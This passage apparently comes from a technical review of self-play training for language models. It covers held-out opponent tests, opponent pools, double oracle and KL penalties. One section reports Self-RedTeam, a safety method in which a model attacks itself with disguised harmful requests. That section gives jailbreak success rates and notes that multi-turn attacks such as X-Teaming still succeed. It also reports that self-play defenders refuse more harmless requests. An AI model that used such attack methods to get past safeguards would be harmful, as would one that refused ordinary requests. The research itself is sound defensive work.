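4. Test every family with both familiar and withheld words, and report the result for each family.

The first step matters particularly for self-play because nobody assigns styles to the model's copies, so the records may contain a strategy the developer never thought of or lack one that seems obvious. Removing a family and retraining gives a cleaner test than testing on one that happens to be absent, but the copies may rediscover it, so the tester must check the new records too.

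Withheld attack families may also be harder for any player to defend against, so the tester should run the same attacks against the model from before self-play. If the trained defender falls from 70% to 45% against the withheld families, while the earlier model falls from 40% to 35%, then about 20 of the 25 points are specific to the trained defender. That fall could still reflect skill that does not carry over rather than a harmful habit. The trained defender still defends better than the earlier model against the withheld families.

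### Strategies withheld in the memory study

Cai and colleagues built a split of this kind for their advice-writing model. Every opponent was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, instructed to follow a particular strategy. Experienced players wrote the first strategies, a language model expanded them into variants, and people then checked that the opponents behaved as instructed. The training set had 32 strategies for rock-paper-scissors and 45 for poker. The test set had 32 new strategies for rock-paper-scissors and 9 for poker.

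The test strategies differ from the training ones in what triggers a change of behaviour, or in when they reveal information. In poker, many play passively at first and become aggressive only in a later betting round. In rock-paper-scissors, many combine several conditions. Cai and colleagues had the strategies play each other and confirmed that, in both games, the training and test sets covered a similar range of strength.

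This split is stricter than one that changes only the wording of a strategy, but less strict than one that withholds whole families of strategies. The test strategies have the same broad aims as the training ones, and every opponent shares the habits of one language model. There are also only nine poker strategies. Against the test opponents, advice from the trained model raised the player's average score from 0.43 to 3.28 in rock-paper-scissors and from −1.36 to 2.03 in poker. Neither the adviser nor the player learned by self-play, so the experiment is useful as a test design but doesn't indicate what a SPIRAL or SPAG model would score.

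Cai and colleagues then changed the opponent during a series of games:

| Opponent in poker | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same throughout | 2.03 |
| Changes every five games | 1.76 |
| Changes every two games | 1.21 |
| Also receives advice from a language model | 1.25 |

The advice became less useful as the opponent changed more often, because the adviser needs several games to confirm or drop a belief. A test with a changing opponent would suit SPIRAL's version of Kuhn poker, where the prompt includes earlier hands. The opponent could fold to every bet for several hands and then start calling, and the tester could count how many hands the model takes to adjust.

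A low score against a new style can mean that the model fails to recognise the style or does not know how to respond to it. Cai and colleagues separated these two causes by giving the player an exact description of its opponent's strategy, without the trained advice. Its score rose only from 0.43 to 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors and from −1.36 to −0.48 in poker. Most of this player's difficulty was therefore in working out or carrying out a good reply.

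### Self-RedTeam and unfamiliar attacks on safety

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with attack styles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which treats safety training as a zero-sum game. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. A separate model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

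In the theoretical version of the game, a defender can always earn zero by refusing, so an equilibrium defender earns at least zero against every possible request. This means the judge rates all its answers as safe. The guarantee covers only unsafe answers that the judge can detect, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. The rewards used in practice also include bonuses for format and for keeping a request's original intent, so the game used in training is not strictly zero-sum.

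For comparison, Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. In training, it soon avoided harmful answers almost perfectly and made correct refusal decisions more often than the self-play defender. On separate benchmarks, the self-play defender did better. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first four rows show the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. In the last row, higher is better.

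| Benchmark | Original model | Defender alone | Self-play | Defender alone, with instruction data | Self-play, with instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

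Without instruction data, self-play roughly halves the success rate of attacks compared with training the defender alone, with a larger reduction on DAN. But both methods leave the model much less able to follow ordinary instructions. Adding instruction data restores that ability but shrinks the advantage of self-play, which disappears on DAN. The self-play models also refuse more harmless requests, so some of their apparent robustness may be general caution. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because without instruction data, self-play raises refusals of harmless requests by less than three points and lowers successful attacks on WildJailbreak by 24 points.

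It is less certain that the changing attacker caused the improvement. The training prompts that Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe are plain requests, which the self-play attacker then disguises. If the other defender saw only the plain requests, practice with any disguised requests might have helped it just as much. Self-play also used 50% more training samples. A fairer control would train a defender on the same number of samples, using a fixed set of disguised requests written by an attacker.

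Attacks became more varied under self-play. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on one tactic out of a list of 35. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The variety was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics with self-play, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The same measure would be useful for Adversarial Taboo, where a low number would indicate that the defender had practised against very few kinds of attack.

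Liu, Jiang and colleagues also used three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model. Against the model trained by self-play with instruction data, success rates fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, which repeatedly revises a single request, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, which searches for effective wording. The rate fell only from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of a single request and reply, so the defender was never trained against attacks that build up over a conversation.

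## Choosing training opponents that make play more robust

Training corrects a weakness only if some training opponent exploits it. A developer who wants a more robust policy can therefore try changing the opponents. The main options are:

| Training opponent | What it offers | Extra cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest copy | Always about as strong as the learner | None | Shares the learner's habits, and training can cycle |
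| A pool of earlier checkpoints | Practice against old strategies | Storage, and loading several models | All checkpoints come from the same starting model |
| A stronger fixed model | Moves the learner would not try | Running a second, often larger, model | The learner may lose too often to learn |
| A mixed pool with deliberately flawed players | Weak and unusual styles | Writing the players and checking how they behave | Covers only flaws that somebody thought of |
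| Double oracle, which keeps adding best responses to a pool | New opponents aimed at current weaknesses | A training run and a set of matches per round | Depends on how good each learned response is |

Drawing opponents evenly from a pool of past checkpoints is the practical form of fictitious play, because each new policy learns to beat a mix of all the earlier ones. This keeps the model from forgetting how to beat its old strategies, but it does not help with a habit that every checkpoint has had from the start.

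### One round of double oracle

An oracle is a procedure that finds a best response, and in the general form of the method each side has one. Each round has three steps:

1. Let every pair of policies in the pool play, and record the win rates.
2. Find the equilibrium weights, which give a mixture that no member of the pool beats on average.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights, and add it to the pool.

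Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, provide win rates that suit an example. They trained neural networks to play competitive Pokémon, a game in which both players choose their moves at the same time and some information stays hidden. Over 100 games per pair, three of their agents (A, B and C for short) form a cycle. The table gives the win rate of the agent in each row:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Equilibrium weight |
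|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 83% | 38% | 42.3% |
| B | 17% | 50% | 83% | 15.4% |
| C | 62% | 17% | 50% | 42.3% |

In a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. Those margins are 66 points for B against C, 24 for C against A, and 66 for A against B. Dividing each by their sum, 156, gives the weights in the table. Against this mixture, A wins

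$$0.423 \times 50 + 0.154 \times 83 + 0.423 \times 38 = 50.0\%$$

of its games, and so do B and C. B gets the smallest weight, although it has the highest rating of all 11 agents in that part of the benchmark.

Fictitious play would instead give each agent a weight of one third. A would then win 57% of its games against the pool, so a learner could score well just by imitating A. Under the equilibrium weights, the learner has to find a strategy that isn't already in the pool to win more than half its games.

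In an invented example, training produces a policy D that beats A 70% of the time, B 40% and C 65%. D wins 63% against the mixture, so it joins the pool. The new equilibrium weights are 16% for A, 32% for B, 0% for C and 52% for D. B's weight has doubled because B is the only agent that beats D. A developer who kept only D would lose the opponent that exposes D's weakness.

The process stops when no new policy wins more than half its games against the mixture. If the oracle finds true best responses, the mixture is then an equilibrium of the whole game. With learned responses, the process may instead stop because training got stuck, as happened to some of the adversaries in the KataGo experiments. The guarantee covers only the mixture, so to benefit from it, a developer would have to keep several models and choose one at random before each game.

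The matches between policies also take compute. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so 200 games per pair is 9,000 games. Training ten separate best responses usually takes much more compute than playing those games, unless the developer divides one training budget among them.

### How strong the opponent should be

The language-model experiments mostly vary the strength or identity of a single opponent. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* makes the broadest comparison, with a method called SCO-PAL. The model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, plays 1,000 games each of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Kuhn poker, Breakthrough (a simplified relative of chess), Nim and Liar's Dice. For each move in each situation, SCO-PAL computes how often the player who made it went on to win. The model first learns to imitate moves that won more than half the time. A second stage makes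 those moves more likely and the others less likely.

The training opponents were random play, a copy of the model, and tree search at six strengths, from 5 to 1,000 simulations per move. Before training, the model won 56.6% of its games against random play and nearly 50% against its copy. Its win rate against tree search fell from 35.2% at the weakest setting to 5.4% at the strongest. Training against the copy led to the highest average win rate over four test opponents. Training against weaker or stronger opponents led to smaller gains.

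The self-play model had these win rates over the six games, with draws counted as half a win:

| Test opponent | Before training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| Random play | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Tree search, 1,000 simulations | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| Average | 32.2% | 50.1% |

The paper describes the improvement as about 30%, which matches the average of the relative gains over the untrained model (56%), SPAG's training method (20%) and imitation of won games (15%).

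The four test opponents were random play, the strongest tree search, and early-2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of the other models had trained against random play and another against the strongest tree search, but the self-play model still did better. No model had trained against GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

The self-play model did much worse against tree search than the average suggests. It lost every game of Connect Four and Nim, and at least 79% of its tic-tac-toe games. Most of its small gain against tree search came from Kuhn poker, where its win rate rose from 20.9% to 45.0%. It also won 45.0% of its Kuhn poker games against both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that the cards mattered more than the opponent.

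The comparison also helps explain why self-play works. SCO-PAL collects all its games before it updates the model, so the self-play opponent is a frozen copy of the untrained model. Self-play's advantage here cannot come from an opponent that keeps changing, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues give for SPIRAL. A better explanation here is that the two players are equally strong. When one side is much stronger, the same winning lines recur, so the records contain fewer different moves. Against a strong opponent, the learner also makes few moves that lead to a win.

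The researchers tested whether the amount of data explained the result by repeating records from games against the weakest tree search until there were as many as in self-play. The model got worse, and worse still when they also matched the numbers of good and bad moves. But repeated records add no new situations, so this shows only that copying data does not help. A fairer test would be to play more games against tree search until the number of different moves matched that in self-play.

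SCO-PAL can also run for several rounds. The first-round model played the untrained model, and the second-round model played the first-round model. The average win rate rose at first but dipped slightly in the third round, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting. Each round used only one earlier version as the opponent, and playing all of them might have prevented the dip.

Strong players may be more useful as examples than as opponents. The model improved by imitating good moves from games that tree search played against itself. It improved most when the search used its weakest setting, five simulations per move. Self-play after this imitation raised the model's win rate against the strongest tree search by another 2.4 points.

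### When a different opponent trains a better player

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe against one of two larger models, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B, and then tested each version over 100 games against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The version trained against Gemini-2.5-Flash won 46% of its games, while the one trained against Qwen3-14B won 75%.

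Overfitting to the training opponent would have produced the opposite result, because only the first model had practised against the test opponent. Qwen3-14B was also the stronger player, winning 66% of its direct games against Gemini. The 29-point gap is more than four standard errors, so chance in the test games does not explain it. It could still reflect differences between training runs, since Lyu and colleagues report one result for each opponent.

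A stronger opponent helped here but not in SCO-PAL. One possible reason is that Lyu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of the game records whose results varied most, which removed many situations in which the learner always loses and so has nothing to learn from. Draws also earned half the reward of a win, so a player in a losing position could still gain something by drawing.

Training against Qwen3-14B instead of Gemini had mixed effects on other tests. The model scored higher on SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning (64.1% vs. 51.2%), but lower on MATH500, which tests mathematics (22.4% vs. 25.8%). It also had a lower success rate in Who's the Spy, a word game in which one of four players secretly has a different word (33% vs. 38%), but a difference of five percentage points over 100 games could easily be chance.

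Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, studied a task closer to a word game. A language model negotiates on behalf of a user, and another model tries to work out the user's private information from its messages. The reward is a score for progress on the task minus half a score for leaked information, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. The opponent does not learn during training. In these results for Qwen3-4B, the test opponent is always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

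| Training opponent | Training runs | Reward | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 | 57.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 19.0% ± 5.3 |

Training against either opponent helped, but training against Qwen3.5 led to a reward 0.13 higher than training against Claude Haiku. This gap is large compared with the variation between the three Qwen3.5 runs. There was only one run against Claude Haiku, so how much results vary with that opponent is unknown.

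Familiarity may explain part of the 18-point gap in the table, because only the Qwen3.5-trained model had trained against the test opponent. Huang and colleagues also tested one Qwen3.5-trained model against Claude Haiku. Training had reduced its leakage by 43.4 points against Qwen3.5 and by 37.6 points against Haiku, so 86.5% of the benefit carried over to an opponent it had not trained against. If the difference of about six points is due to familiarity, then familiarity accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Testing the Haiku-trained model against Haiku would complete the comparison.

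Sampling one opponent at several temperatures is an easy way to vary its play. Qwen3.5 recovered between 25.5% and 26.1% of the information on average at each of four temperatures, but not the same items. Combining the results from all four yielded 26% to 39% more items than any one temperature alone. Such a pool of opponents is still narrow because every member is the same model with the same prompt.

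### Pools in Pokémon and poker

None of these language-model experiments compares a varied pool of opponents with self-play. Cai and colleagues trained an advice-writing model against dozens of prompted strategies, but without self-play. The closest comparisons come from smaller networks that play a single game.

Angliss and colleagues trained Pokémon agents by self-play, fictitious play and double oracle, with the same number of game steps for each. Some agents started from random networks and others from a network that had imitated human games. They repeated this with sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. The average Elo ratings over the four sets, where higher means stronger, come to:

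| Method | Random start | Start from human games |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,614 | 1,690 |
| Fictitious play | 1,617 | 1,709 |
| Double oracle | 1,543 | 1,680 |

Starting from human games raised the average by 77 to 137 points, while the largest gap between methods that started the same way was 74 points. No method was best in every setting. Among agents that started from human games, fictitious play had the highest rating with 1 and 30 teams, self-play with 3, and double oracle with 10.

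These ratings measure strength against the other agents in the benchmark. To measure exploitability, Angliss and colleagues trained an adversary against the highest-rated agent for each set of teams. After three million training steps, the adversary won about 100% of its games against all four. At least one of those agents was trained with fictitious play and at least one with double oracle, so neither method was enough to prevent exploitation.

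The test does not show which method gives the most protection, because the adversary's win rate is at or near the maximum against all of them. Recording how many steps the adversary needed to reach, say, a 90% win rate might have distinguished them. The agents were not weak players. The best one-team agent won some matches against a person who had qualified for the Pokémon World Championships, although strong players learned to beat it after enough games.

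One reason fictitious play did not help more may be that Angliss and colleagues kept only the last policy it produced, while the theory concerns the average of all its policies. An agent trained to beat a pool of opponents can have a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits.

Murgoci and colleagues built a more varied pool of opponents for their poker agent, AlphaExploitem, by combining a league of the strongest checkpoints, a store of other past checkpoints, and hand-written flawed players, such as ones that bet too often or too rarely. A new checkpoint joins the league only if it is rated above the weakest member, so the league on its own would gradually lose its weak players. The store and the flawed players keep weak play in the training data.

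In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blind per hand from flawed players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only on a league. Its results were similar against flawed players it had not trained against. This is good evidence that training against some kinds of bad play carries over to other kinds, at least in a small game.

Besides the change in its training pool, AlphaExploitem also receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. When Murgoci and colleagues hid that record, the agent's winnings fell by about half, to roughly the level of the league-only agent. The flawed players therefore seem to help mainly when the agent can recognise its opponent. A language model could do this in SPIRAL's multi-hand version of Kuhn poker, but not in a single game of tic-tac-toe.

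An agent that wins more from flawed players can still be easy to exploit. For example, an agent that learns to call a frequent bluffer with every Queen loses an extra chip per call once the opponent stops bluffing. Murgoci and colleagues report that their agent stayed close to equilibrium play against strong opponents, but their flawed players never change style, so the results do not show how the agent would respond to such a change.

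Researchers could use one-hand Kuhn poker to compare ways of choosing a language model's training opponents with little compute. Each method would start from the same model and use the same number of training games. Only the opponents would differ: the latest copy of the model, checkpoints drawn with equal probability from all those saved, or those checkpoints plus models prompted to play with flaws. Researchers could run each method several times and compare how exploitable the resulting models are. They would also need to check that the prompted models play as instructed.

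### What a penalty for departing from the starting model can do

Some training methods subtract a penalty when the model's choices move away from those of the starting model. For a single decision against a fixed opponent, the model then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average payoff of move $a$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

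$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

so a move that was very rare at the start stays rare unless its payoff is large compared with $\beta$.

This protects against changes that bring little reward. Two copies of a model are less likely to start using a private code or broken sentences, because the starting model rarely produces either.

The penalty also preserves weaknesses. Suppose the starting model bets with the Jack in Kuhn poker once in 100,000 opportunities, and its opponent calls only with the King. Betting the Jack then earns half a chip more than checking. With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty limits the increase in the odds of a bet to a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, so the model would bluff only about 12 times in 100,000. For it to bluff a third of the time, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.046.

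If the reference model changes each round, as in SPAG, the limit on bluffing loosens too. Three rounds with the same payoffs could raise the bluffing rate to about 1.8%.

The experiments do not show how much the penalty matters in practice. Huang and colleagues used a penalty, and their Qwen3-4B model did not get worse on four tests of mathematics and story understanding. Lyu and colleagues did not use one, and their small model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose from 37.9% to 47.9% after tic-tac-toe training. None of these tests measures exploitability.

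### More games or more opponents

GameSmith adds games but not opponents. Whether added games also help a model against new opponents has to be tested directly.

Lyu and colleagues provide such a test, because their models trained against Qwen3-14B and then played tic-tac-toe against Gemini-2.5-Flash. They added mathematics problems and other games to the training, either mixing all tasks in each update or updating on one task at a time:

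| Training tasks | 1.5B model, mixed / one at a time | 7B model, mixed / one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe alone | 75% | 78% |
| With mathematics and matrix games | 50% / 41% | 45% / 55% |
| With Who's the Spy as well | 28% / 80% | 27% / 36% |

Matrix games are one-move games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the model reads the payoffs from a table. In seven of the eight cases, adding tasks lowered the success rate against this held-out opponent. In the other case, the rate rose from 75% to 80%, which could be due to chance. The results show that variety is no substitute for practice in the game being tested, but they do not show that variety itself is harmful, because the added tasks may have left less practice for tic-tac-toe.

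In SPIRAL's tests against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model trained on three games did better than the poker specialist in Kuhn poker but worse than the negotiation specialist in negotiation, and neither difference is reliable.

Models are often tested on new games against weak opponents. SCO-PAL's model played three games it had not trained on, each against an opponent that moved at random. Its success rate rose from 88% to 92% in Pig and from 37% to 60% in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell from 71% to 67% in a sealed-bid auction. Even the gains are little evidence of how well the model would play against a capable opponent it had not faced before.

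A developer could separate the effects of varied games and varied opponents by training four models, one for each combination of a target game alone or with other games, and one opponent or several. All four would get the same amount of practice in the target game. Testing them in that game against the same held-out opponents would show whether more games, more opponents or only the combination makes play more robust.
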